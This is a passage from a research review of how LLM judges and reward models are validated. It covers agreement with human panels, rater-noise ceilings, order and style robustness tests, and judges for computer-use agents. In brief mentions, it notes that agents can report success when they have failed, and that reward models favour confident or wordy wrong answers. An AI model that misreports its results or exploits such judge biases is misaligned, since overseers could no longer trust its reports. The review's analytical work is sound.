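Here $\mu_{\text{human}}$ is the average kappa over the three pairs of experts, and $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ is the standard deviation of those three kappas. If the pairs have kappas of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82, the average is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.016. A judge with a kappa of 0.79 then gets a z of -0.6, and one with 0.77 gets -1.8. Han and colleagues count a z between -1 and 1 as human-like, and 23 judges fell in that range. Another four scored above 1 and also passed, for a total of 27.

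The 27 judges that passed the second step, the kappa test, are the 27 with the highest correlations, so raising the first threshold from 0.80 to 0.825 would have selected the same ones. Han and colleagues motivate the kappa test with an imaginary judge that scores everything 0.3 too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. However, every real judge with a correlation of at least 0.80 also had a kappa above 0.70. A three-point scale with a reference answer probably leaves little room for a judge to be consistently harsh, and the test may matter more when judges rate style on a ten-point scale.

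The pass mark is also generous. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.801, and only five judges reached it. Qwen3-30B scored lower, at 0.780, but its z is almost exactly zero. Han and colleagues explain that the human average changes depending on which judge is in the group, but their formula for that average includes only pairs of humans, so the judge can't affect it.

They call the four judges with a z above 1 "super-consistent", and wonder whether these judges are more reliable than people or are flattening real differences of opinion. A simpler explanation may be that each expert makes some mistakes. When two experts are compared, both experts' mistakes lower their agreement. When an expert is compared with a steady judge, only that expert's mistakes and the few the judge makes lower it. A good judge should therefore agree with people somewhat more than people agree with each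 other.

### One judge and two panels

These comparisons treat "the humans" as a single standard. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows how much agreement can depend on who the raters are. It uses data from SummEval, in which 16 systems each summarised the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article's facts, fluency and relevance. Most datasets merge such ratings into one score, but SummEval keeps the expert and crowdworker ratings separate.

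Narayanan had one judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rate all 1,600 summaries. Each rating is the average of the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave each digit, rather than the single digit the model would write. The table gives Pearson correlations.

| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
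| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A developer who had only the expert ratings would consider this a decent judge, while one who had only the crowd ratings would consider its scores worthless.

The last column shows that the crowdworkers did not click at random. Each one's ratings can be predicted fairly well from those of the other four, and on relevance the crowdworkers agree with one another slightly more than the experts do.

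A lack of capability doesn't explain the judge's low agreement with the crowd. Narayanan repeated the test with six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Averaged over the four qualities, the judge's correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55 as size increased, though not steadily, while its correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The three experts, who are presumably good readers, predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did.

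Summary length doesn't explain the gap either. The crowd's ratings hardly follow length, with correlations all below 0.09. The judge's scores do respond to length, but removing that influence barely changes how strongly they separate the 16 systems. SummEval suggests that there may have been a halo effect, in which crowdworkers let a general impression colour all four ratings. There is some sign of one, but the crowd's overall impression has a correlation of only 0.07 with the experts', so the two groups' general impressions differ as well.

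To find out what the crowd was responding to, Narayanan measured how much of the variation in each panel's ratings depends on which system wrote the summary. The system accounts for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but about 1% in the crowd's, which is the amount expected by chance with 16 systems. The article being summarised accounts for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's ratings, compared with 6% expected by chance. These crowd ratings therefore could not help a benchmark rank summarisation systems, however well the raters agree.

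Most of the crowd's agreement is still unexplained. The five crowdworkers agree with one another about individual summaries, but their shared views are almost unrelated to the system, the length, the experts' opinion or the judge's. A data error that attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the same article would produce this pattern. Narayanan verified the copy by reproducing published figures for agreement within each panel, but such an error would not change those figures. SummEval also reports a correlation near zero between the panels, so any such error would have to be in the original release. This is only a possibility, but someone should check it before drawing conclusions about crowdworkers.

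The panels also worked differently. The crowdworkers rated once, alone, while the experts rated twice and could see one another's first ratings the second time. Before seeing those ratings, the experts agreed less than the crowdworkers did, with an alpha of 0.41 against 0.49. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 in the second round. Narayanan doesn't blame the crowdworkers' skill for the final gap, and the experiment can't separate the effect of who rated from the effect of how they rated.

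It also covers only one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt, whose criteria differed from those the human raters saw. Narayanan does cite a 2021 precedent from machine translation, where professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems quite differently and some automatic metrics agreed more closely with the professionals. In JUDGE-BENCH, by contrast, models were closer to non-experts. SummEval's comparison is cleaner because both panels rated the same summaries, but neither result supports a general rule about which group a judge will resemble.

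It is hard to find out how common such splits are. Narayanan examined 13 datasets used to validate judges, and only SummEval had everything a full version of this check needs, including separate ratings of the same items from two identifiable panels. HelpSteer2 keeps only the three annotators, out of up to five, who agree most, which makes its raters look more reliable than they were. PPE's best predictor, agreement with Chatbot Arena votes, is likewise agreement with one particular group of people.

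### The ceiling from rater noise

Even a perfect judge can't reach a correlation of 1 with noisy ratings. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, defines a perfect judge as one that gives every item its expected rating, meaning the average over endlessly many raters of the same kind. A real panel's average is that expected rating plus some noise, so the highest correlation one can expect is

$$\text{ceiling} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the expected ratings}}{\text{variance of the panel's average ratings}}} = \sqrt{R_k}$$

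The fraction under the root is $R_k$, the reliability of a panel of $k$ raters. It is also roughly the correlation between two such panels rating the same items. If 80% of the variance is real and 20% is noise, a second panel would correlate with the first at 0.80, but a perfect judge would reach 0.89 because it adds no noise of its own.

Adding raters raises the ceiling. If $R_1$ is the correlation between two single raters, then

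$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

For coherence in SummEval, two crowdworkers' ratings correlate at 0.49, which gives five crowdworkers a reliability of 0.83 and puts a ceiling of 0.91 on a judge's correlation with them. The three experts have a reliability of 0.79 and a ceiling of 0.89, well above the judge's actual correlation with them of 0.57.

Cumlin contributes a version for datasets in which some items have more ratings, or more disagreement, than others. To test it, Cumlin split the ratings of about 5,000 speech clips in half and used one half to predict the correlation between the two. The predicted and actual correlations were both 0.80.

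The ceiling can help tell a bad judge from bad data. Cumlin applied it to a program that predicts how good a speech recording sounds:

| Recordings | Correlation with listeners | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Bandpass filtered | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Clean | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| With bursts of distortion | 0.39 | 0.70 |

The program's scores agree with listeners' ratings much less on clean recordings than overall, partly because listeners rate clean speech less reliably. On bursts of distortion, agreement is so far below the ceiling set by the listeners' reliability that the program's own errors must also contribute.

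Researchers often use a lower benchmark, the correlation between one rater and the average of the others. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports both this correlation and the square root of the reliability. It explains that the correlation describes a typical human rater, including that rater's own noise, while the square root of the reliability describes an ideal model. On relevance in SummEval, Narayanan's judge reaches 0.594, practically the same as one expert's 0.595 against the other two, so it matches a typical expert but is still below the ceiling of 0.85.

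Some of JUDGE-BENCH's upper bounds are meaningless because of how they were calculated. Bavaresco and colleagues correlated single ratings with the average of all raters, which includes the single rating itself. Three raters answering at random would each still correlate with the average at $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58. On Topical Chat, a set of conversations scored by three raters, the bound for ratings on a scale is 0.56 and the raters' alpha is 0.08, so the bound reflects almost no real agreement. GPT-4o's score of 0.26 looks poor beside 0.56 but may be about as good as the data allow. The bound can also be too low when raters do agree. On recipes, GPT-4o scored 0.78 against a bound of 0.65, which is possible because a good judge can predict an average better than one rater does.

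None of this would have exposed the problem in SummEval, because reliability does not guarantee validity for human panels any more than it does for judges. Both panels are reliable, so the usual correction, dividing a correlation by its ceiling, raises the judge's correlation with the crowd on coherence only from 0.030 to 0.033.

### When raters disagree

The noise formula treats every disagreement as error around one true rating. But people often disagree because the item is a close call, and such items can make a judge look better than it is. Elangovan and colleagues show this using Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge on MNLI, a dataset in which five people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

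| Items | Share of items | Alpha among the people | Alpha between the judge and the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the judge seems to match people as well as they match each other, but it does worse than the people do on items where all five of them agree.

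Part of that pattern comes from how the table is built. Selecting the items on which five people agree makes their alpha 1.00 by definition, and a sixth person would probably fall short of that, as the judge does. The overall comparison is also uneven, because the judge's most frequent answer out of 20 is compared with a human majority, while the human figure compares individuals with each other. A developer should still worry that the judge disagreed with all five people on 11% of the unanimous items. Those are likely to be clear mistakes, and they can't be seen in the overall figure of 0.72.

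A simulation shows the same thing about close calls. If two people disagree on a yes/no question, a coin flip must match one of their answers, so it agrees with them at least as often as they agree with each other. In a dataset with enough disagreement, even random labels can look comparable to human ones. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's results separately for items with high and low human agreement.

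For matters of taste, one proposal is to compare whole distributions of ratings. Items are grouped by their median human rating, and the distribution of the judge's ratings in each group is compared with that of all the human ratings. The measure of difference, Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Plotting the same groups can reveal patterns that a correlation would not. For example, Mistral Large never gave a summary 1 for coherence and hardly ever gave 5, although 24% of the summaries had a human median of 5.

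However, pooled ratings don't show whether a judge agrees with humans on individual items. When Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 each judged 38 comparisons of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet had the better (lower) divergence, 0.13 against 0.18, but it matched the human majority on only 50% of the comparisons, against 61% for GPT-4. The sample is tiny, but it shows why Elangovan and colleagues want the divergence used only as a supplement to the usual measures.

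*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies a different problem, which is that one person may find more than one rating reasonable. For example, whether a sarcastic comment is toxic can depend on context that the rater doesn't have, or on what the instructions mean by "toxic". Most rating tasks still force the rater to choose a single answer.

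Suppose that of 100 people, 30 consider a comment toxic, 30 consider it harmless and 40 think either answer is defensible. If those 40 all pick "harmless" when forced to choose, the result is 70 to 30 for harmless. A judge could have the same mixture of views but pick "toxic" when either answer would do. Its result would be 70 to 30 for toxic, and the standard comparison would show a disagreement. If the people and the judge could mark every answer they found reasonable, they would agree perfectly, with 70% accepting each answer.

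Guerdan and colleagues prove that these sets of reasonable answers can't be recovered from forced choices unless the task tells raters what to do when several answers fit. In their experiments on 11 rating tasks, the usual method picked a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen with sets of answers. An earlier version of the paper includes an example with toxic comments. Of eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on forced choices and Mistral Small came second to last, but Mistral Small came first when measured against sets of answers.

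The "true" ranking in these experiments is partly simulated, though. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often someone who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". They tried a range of values taken from the judges, which could give both a forced choice and a list of every acceptable answer. For the fluency of summaries, the estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across judges. When the assumed figure for people was below about 0.2, the best ordinary measure did almost as well as the new one. Nobody has yet shown what the figure is for real raters.

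The cheapest remedy is to rewrite the task, for example by adding a "maybe" option with instructions to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Where that is impossible, Guerdan and colleagues would have people and judges mark every reasonable answer, then compare how often each answer was marked. This costs more because the human raters have more work to do. For a dataset that already has forced choices, collecting both kinds of rating on 100 items was enough to correct most of the error in their simulation.

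## Robustness tests: order, length, style and rewording

In a robustness test, the tester changes something irrelevant to quality, such as the order of two answers, runs the autorater again and counts how often the verdict changes. This doesn't require human ratings, or the decision about which people to trust that SummEval's two panels show is necessary when comparing an autorater with people. Such tests have found serious faults in leading reward models and LLM judges. Passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing one, since a consistent autorater can still be wrong.

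### Swapping the order of two answers

In an order test, a judge compares each pair of answers twice, in separate conversations, with the order swapped the second time. The judge is consistent if it prefers the same answer both times, but if it picks the same position, its verdict changed with the order. CoBBLEr, the bias benchmark on which FLAMe did well, includes a test like this.

If the test set specifies which answer is better, the judge can be right in both orders, wrong in both, or flip. With $R$, $W$ and $F$ as the shares of pairs with each outcome,

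$$\text{consistency} = R + W \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy} = R + \frac{F}{2}$$

because a flipping judge is right in exactly one of the two orders. Suppose a judge compares ten pairs, gets six right in both orders and one wrong in both, and flips on three. Its consistency is 70%, and its accuracy over the 20 verdicts is 75%.

| Judge | Right in both | Wrong in both | Flips | Consistency | Accuracy |
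|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge in the example | 60% | 10% | 30% | 70% | 75% |
| Always picks the first answer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the worse answer | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If a judge flips on a share $F$ of the pairs, its accuracy is at most $1 - F/2$. Its accuracy can still be anywhere from 0 to 100% if it never flips.

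Conventional reward models score each response separately, so the order of the responses can't affect them and they always pass an order test. Even the reward model that Malik and colleagues deliberately trained on flipped preferences passes, though it scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2.

### Flip rates of real judges

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders. When they had to name a winner, flip rates (the share of pairs where the verdict changed with the order) ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports a flip rate of 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini on the WP-Bench dataset, which limits its accuracy there to about 61%.

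Some flips are harmless. If two summaries are equally good, a judge that has to pick one may choose based on position, and neither choice is wrong. Letting judges answer "equal" helps identify these cases.

A flip also doesn't mean that the judge was guessing. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges compared original machine learning research with a version containing a planted flaw, and they often correctly preferred the original in only one order. Claude Opus 4.7 then checked whether the explanations for those correct verdicts identified the flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible position effects, but its explanations identified the flaw in 92% of cases. It could recognise the flaws, but whether it did depended on the order.

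Flip rates measure something different from the position bias that Norman and colleagues report, which is how far one position's share of wins is from half (0.002 to 0.192 across their 21 judges). A judge that picks at random has no position bias in this sense but flips on half of the pairs.

### RM-Bench: when the wrong answer looks better

Style can affect a conventional reward model's scores, although the order of the responses can't. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of style with 1,327 prompts on chat, safety, maths and code. Each prompt has a right and a wrong response, which can differ by a single word. In one item, the right response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says quantum entanglement.

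Every response comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Comparing each right version with each wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. Three are Normal, where both responses have the same style. Three are Easy, where the right response is more elaborate, and three are Hard, where the wrong response is more elaborate.

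One reward model scored the concise correct answer about the cat 4.48 and the same sentence with the wrong word 4.47. It scored a longer wrong answer 4.66.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 85.4 | 70.7 | 45.1 | 67.1 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 87.2 | 70.2 | 40.2 | 65.9 |
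| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

Skywork had the highest average score of nearly 40 models, but it did worse than guessing on the Hard comparisons, where the wrong response looks better. It scored 28.4% on the Hard maths comparisons. Thirteen of the top 20 models scored below 50% on Hard.

SOLAR has the highest Hard score of the 20 models, but it does worse on Easy than on Hard, so it must prefer plainer answers. A high Hard score can therefore come from a bias toward plain answers, and the Normal score is the better guide to whether a model detects errors.

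Newer reward models can also be biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, each with a wrong solution and a correct one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words in their normal form and 477 in a wordy form. An older model gave wordy solutions higher scores. Several leading models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, gave them lower scores, and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. All five models also scored confident wrong answers above hesitant wrong ones.

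RM-Bench treats detail as irrelevant, which is debatable for chat. Its concise correct chat answers average 40 tokens (word pieces), while the detailed wrong ones average more than 400. A user might reasonably prefer a full explanation with one mistake to a single correct sentence. The low maths scores are more worrying, because good formatting doesn't make a wrong solution useful.

Language models acting as judges have since become much better at this. GPT-5 averaged 93.8 on RM-Bench in Xu and colleagues' tests of FARE. Conventional reward models can still score poorly. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports Hard scores of 45 to 60 for five of them. It lists InternLM2-7B-Reward at 58.3, 13 points above its score in the 2024 table, so the two papers probably average the results differently.

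### Whether RM-Bench scores predicted better outputs

Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models trained on different preference data, each of which had been used to train a policy with PPO. RM-Bench scores correlated at 0.55 with the policies' results on maths, code and safety tests, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench scores.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's summary implies by calling the correlation strong. The p-value is 0.07, which is consistent with a calculation over only 12 points (four reward models on three kinds of task). The paper also uses Hard accuracy for maths and safety but Normal accuracy for code, and choosing the measure separately for each task makes a good correlation easier to find. For best-of-N sampling on maths and code, the paper plots gains that rise with the RM-Bench score but gives no correlation coefficient.

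BiasReducer allows a more direct test because it reduces a reward model's biases by editing only the final layer, which turns the model's internal representation of a response into a score. The edit makes the score depend less on features such as length or a confident tone, and it raised the average Hard score of the five reward models from 52.5 to 60.8. Liu, Miao and colleagues then used one of these models, before and after editing, for best-of-N sampling and for training with GRPO. With the edited version, the outputs were less wordy and less sycophantic (inclined to flatter or agree with the user), but Claude Sonnet 5 rated their overall quality about the same.

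### reWordBench: the same pairs in different words

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 changes to RewardBench's items and measured how far ranking accuracy fell. None of the changes should affect which response is better. Some follow a fixed template, such as adding quotation marks. Others imitate everyday noise, with paraphrases, typos, or a translation into Spanish and back. The rest target code, maths or safety items.

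The team tested ten leading models from December 2024. The table gives accuracy before and after five of the changes.

| Change | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | QRM-Llama3.1-8B | InternLM2-20B-Reward | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 91 → 92 | 71 → 74 | 92 → 91 | 79 → 77 |
| Keyboard typos | 91 → 87 | 75 → 81 | 88 → 82 | 83 → 66 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 75 → 65 | 88 → 80 | 83 → 68 |
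| Spanish and back | 90 → 75 | 75 → 70 | 88 → 74 | 83 → 70 |
| Maths answer formats swapped | 95 → 73 | 55 → 53 | 94 → 95 | 91 → 71 |

The last row tests whether models use formatting as a shortcut. In RewardBench's maths pairs, the right response always puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, InternLM2's score did not drop, but both Skywork models lost about 20 points, so they had relied partly on the box.

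These faults also affect rankings. Of the seven conventional reward models, the most accurate on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. Deliberately misleading additions caused the largest drops in accuracy, some to far below 50%, but they test resistance to deception more than everyday robustness.

The paraphrase results may exaggerate the problem. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and it could have obscured the small error that made one response worse. Adding quotation marks, which can't obscure an error, had little effect.

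The change in accuracy can also understate instability, because verdicts that become correct offset those that become wrong. QRM became more accurate with typos, so more of its verdicts must have changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Counting every changed verdict would include both kinds of change.

### Training a reward model to be robust

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. If $s$ is the human rating of response $y$, and $\tilde y$ is the paraphrase, the loss is

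$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + 10\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

The table compares it with a reward model trained in the standard way, before and after the reWordBench changes.

| RewardBench category | Standard training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

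The drop in accuracy shrinks in every category, even though most of the changes are very different from paraphrases. But on Safety, the robust model is less accurate both before and after the changes, so its smaller drop is not an improvement. A reward model that gave every response the same score would show no drop at all, but it would be useless because it couldn't tell good responses from bad ones.

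The robust model still did better when used to select responses. In one test it picked the best of 64 responses to each prompt, and in another the policy was fine-tuned on its picks. Llama-3-70B-Instruct preferred the resulting outputs to those from the standard reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. When the outputs were nearly equal in length, it preferred them in 52% to 58% of comparisons, but the samples had only 100 to 250 pairs.

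This is some of the best evidence that robustness matters downstream, since the robust model had lower RewardBench accuracy in all four categories. But the extra data might explain part of the gain. Wu and colleagues left out of this comparison a reward model they had trained on the same paraphrases as ordinary extra data, which also made it somewhat more robust. The judge was also the model that wrote the paraphrases, so human readers might see a different benefit.

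### Eight judges: order, padding and repeated votes

Better judges may also be more robust. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this with four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs that includes deceptive wrong answers, the smallest Qwen3 flipped on 32.0% of pairs and the MiniMax models on 11.7% to 14.7%. Verbosity bias, measured by adding harmless padding, was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 and about 0.13 for MiniMax.

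Across the eight judges, accuracy on LLMBar and the flip rate correlated at -0.957. This result comes from one dataset and judges of very different quality, so it may not justify using flip rates as an easy substitute for accuracy.

A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. On LLMBar, the smallest Qwen3 had an accuracy of 46.3%, so by the formulas above it was right in both orders on roughly 30% of pairs and wrong in both on 38%. It was therefore consistent on about two-thirds of the pairs, but wrong on most of those. On PandaLM, a broader dataset, it was about as accurate as the largest Qwen3 (77.9% and 76.9%), so the larger model's advantage on LLMBar did not carry over.

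Asking a judge the same question several times helps less when its errors are correlated. If a judge is right 70% of the time, a majority of five votes is right 84% of the time when its errors are independent, but still only 70% when it makes the same errors every time. Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes for Qwen3 on LLMBar, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. Five votes raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Combining different judges also helped less than it would have with independent errors.

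### Whether robustness transfers better than accuracy

Li and colleagues ranked seven judges by robustness to answer order on each of six benchmarks, and the rankings from any two benchmarks correlated at 0.71 to 1.00. Norman and colleagues ranked judges by accuracy, and their MT-Bench ranking correlated at only about 0.5 with their rankings on two other benchmarks.

But Li and colleagues' measure is itself a strict form of accuracy, because it requires the judge to be right in both orders. They also report plain consistency for their own benchmark, JudgeReva, in which each wrong answer contains a planted error. The rest of this table follows from those figures.

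| Judge | Right in both | Wrong in both | Flips | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.3 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.6 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.0 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 93.7 | 91.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 92.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 72.9 | 14.4 | 12.7 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.3 | 11.7 | 17.0 | 83.0 | 79.8 |
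| GPT-4o-mini | 61.0 | 19.9 | 19.1 | 80.9 | 70.6 |

GPT-4o-mini gives the same verdict in both orders 81% of the time, and a quarter of those consistent verdicts are wrong. Running both orders and treating flips as ties would remove the effect of order but not correct these errors.

The same data allow a rough test of whether order robustness or accuracy transfers better between benchmarks. Between JudgeReva and JudgeBench, the judges' ranks by order robustness correlate at 0.71 and their ranks by accuracy at about 0.68. The accuracy figure uses JudgeBench's knowledge and reasoning items, for which Li and colleagues give accuracy. The difference between the two correlations comes entirely from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B swapping ranks, and their accuracies on JudgeReva are only half a point apart, so I see no sign here that robustness transfers better. Norman and colleagues' 0.5 is not a fair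 comparison either, because they tested three times as many judges and counted ties.

The correlation of 1.00 is between JudgeBench and JudgeBench-Pro, which adds misleading material to JudgeBench's pairs. The judges ranked the same on both, but their scores were much lower on JudgeBench-Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right in both orders on 66% of JudgeBench's pairs but only 16% of JudgeBench-Pro's. Flip rates vary just as much between datasets. GPT-4o-mini flips on 19% of JudgeReva's pairs and 79% of WP-Bench's, so a low flip rate on one dataset may not hold on another.

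A judge that is robust to one change may not be robust to others. Llama 3.3 70B judged 95% of JudgeReva's items correctly both before and after a stylistic rewrite, but only 64% both before and after the wrong answer was padded to twice its length. Judges' ranks by style robustness correlate at only 0.39 with their ranks by order robustness. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) also found no judge that was robust to every change. Its judges were steadier on two safety benchmarks with mostly yes/no verdicts than on essays scored from 1 to 6, perhaps partly because a small shift in judgement can turn a 4 into a 5 but rarely turns a yes into a no.

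The order swap is most useful for ruling out judges before anyone has labelled any data. A team that needs 90% accuracy can reject any judge that changes its verdict on more than 20% of pairs when the answers are swapped, provided one answer in each pair is better. To choose among the remaining judges, the team needs labelled examples.

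## Judging computer-use agents and individual preferences

The tests so far mostly measure how well models judge which written answer is better for people in general. Developers also need to judge agents that operate a computer and answers whose quality depends on who is asking. Models that judge text well usually judge ordinary agent runs well too, but on a set of hard runs the best of 27 judges was no more accurate than always answering "fail". The claim that a new benchmark for individual preferences predicts best-of-N and PPO results is based on only six reward models, and the evidence doesn't support it.

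### From one answer to a long record

A computer-use agent is a language model that carries out tasks on a computer, phone or website by reading screenshots, clicking and typing. The record of one run contains a screenshot and the agent's reasoning and action for each step, and can be a hundred steps long. A judge has to decide from this record whether the agent completed the task.

The detail that shows whether an agent succeeded may appear in only one screenshot, or nowhere in the record of its run. If an agent saves a spreadsheet with a wrong formula, the last screenshot may show only that the file was saved. A judge that has only the record can't open the file to check. You et al. give this limitation as a reason to let judges gather evidence themselves. The agent can also report success when it has failed.

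Many agent benchmarks instead use a hand-written program for each task to check the final result. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared such programs and 12 LLM judges with expert labels for 1,302 runs by web agents. No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed. No judge was best on every web benchmark. The programs had 83.8% precision but identified only 55.9% of the successful runs. Some later judges do better. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.2% precision for its own judge, which identifies 79.2% of the successful runs.

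### Labelling the runs in OSReward

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of these judges, covering 1,019 runs on websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows. Annotators wrote about 1,500 task instructions and kept about 800 after checking one another's work. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models then attempted the tasks.

After an automatic filter removed runs with technical faults, three annotators independently read each of the remaining 1,128 runs in full. They counted a run as a failure if the agent guessed the answer instead of finding it, even if the guess was right. All three agreed on 75% of the runs, and two senior reviewers settled the rest together. They discarded 109 runs with quality problems, leaving 440 successes and 579 failures.

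Sun and colleagues report a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha of 0.797 for the first round of labels. The usual formula gives about 0.66 for the same rate of agreement, so people also found many of these runs hard to judge. The hardest 284 runs form a separate set, OSReward-Hard, and 70% of them are failures. While choosing them, the reviewers re-examined 373 runs and found 18 wrong labels, so a few errors probably remain in the other runs.

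### Scores of the 27 judges

Each judge received the instruction, the text of every step and the last five screenshots, and answered "success" or "fail". The table shows nine of the 27 judges, plus OS-Shepherd-9B, a small model the team trained for this task. "Balanced" is the average of the two columns before it, so a judge that always gives the same answer gets 50.

| Judge | All runs: accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Hard runs: accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Balanced |
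|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 67.7 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 59.2 | 90.7 | 45.5 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87.4 | 86.8 | 87.9 | 58.1 | 43.0 | 64.6 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.8 | 95.2 | 78.6 | 58.5 | 91.9 | 43.9 | 67.9 |
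| GPT-5.2 | 83.9 | 73.0 | 92.2 | 63.0 | 30.2 | 77.3 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 96.8 | 69.0 | 39.4 | 90.7 | 17.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4 | 99.8 | 46.3 | 31.1 | 98.8 | 1.5 | 50.2 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 60.2 | 66.3 | 57.6 | 61.9 |

On the full set, models that judge text well mostly judge computer-use agents well too. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Norman and colleagues' text benchmarks, rank third and fourth here, and GPT-4o is near the bottom on most of these tests. Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by only about two runs, so the order of the top two means little.

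Scores on the hard runs track text-benchmark scores much less closely. GPT-5 beats GPT-4o by a wide margin on JudgeBench, but their balanced scores on OSReward-Hard are nearly the same, because GPT-5 rejects most of the successes and GPT-4o accepts most of the failures. Opus 4.8's accuracy of 69.7% is exactly what a judge would get by always answering "fail".

The balanced scores also change which judges look good. Their standard error is about three points, so Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B are level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Sonnet and Qwen seem to distinguish good runs from bad ones about as well as the other two, but they accept runs far more readily. That is still a serious fault in a judge used for training, because such a judge would reward more than half of the hard failures.

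### Typical errors

Across all the judges, two-thirds of errors were acceptances of unfinished tasks. Sun and colleagues say this was every judge's most common error, making up at least 48% of its mistakes. The bias toward accepting is common, but the claim can't be true of GPT-5.2, which by the figures in the table wrongly rejected about 119 successful runs and wrongly accepted only about 45 failed ones.

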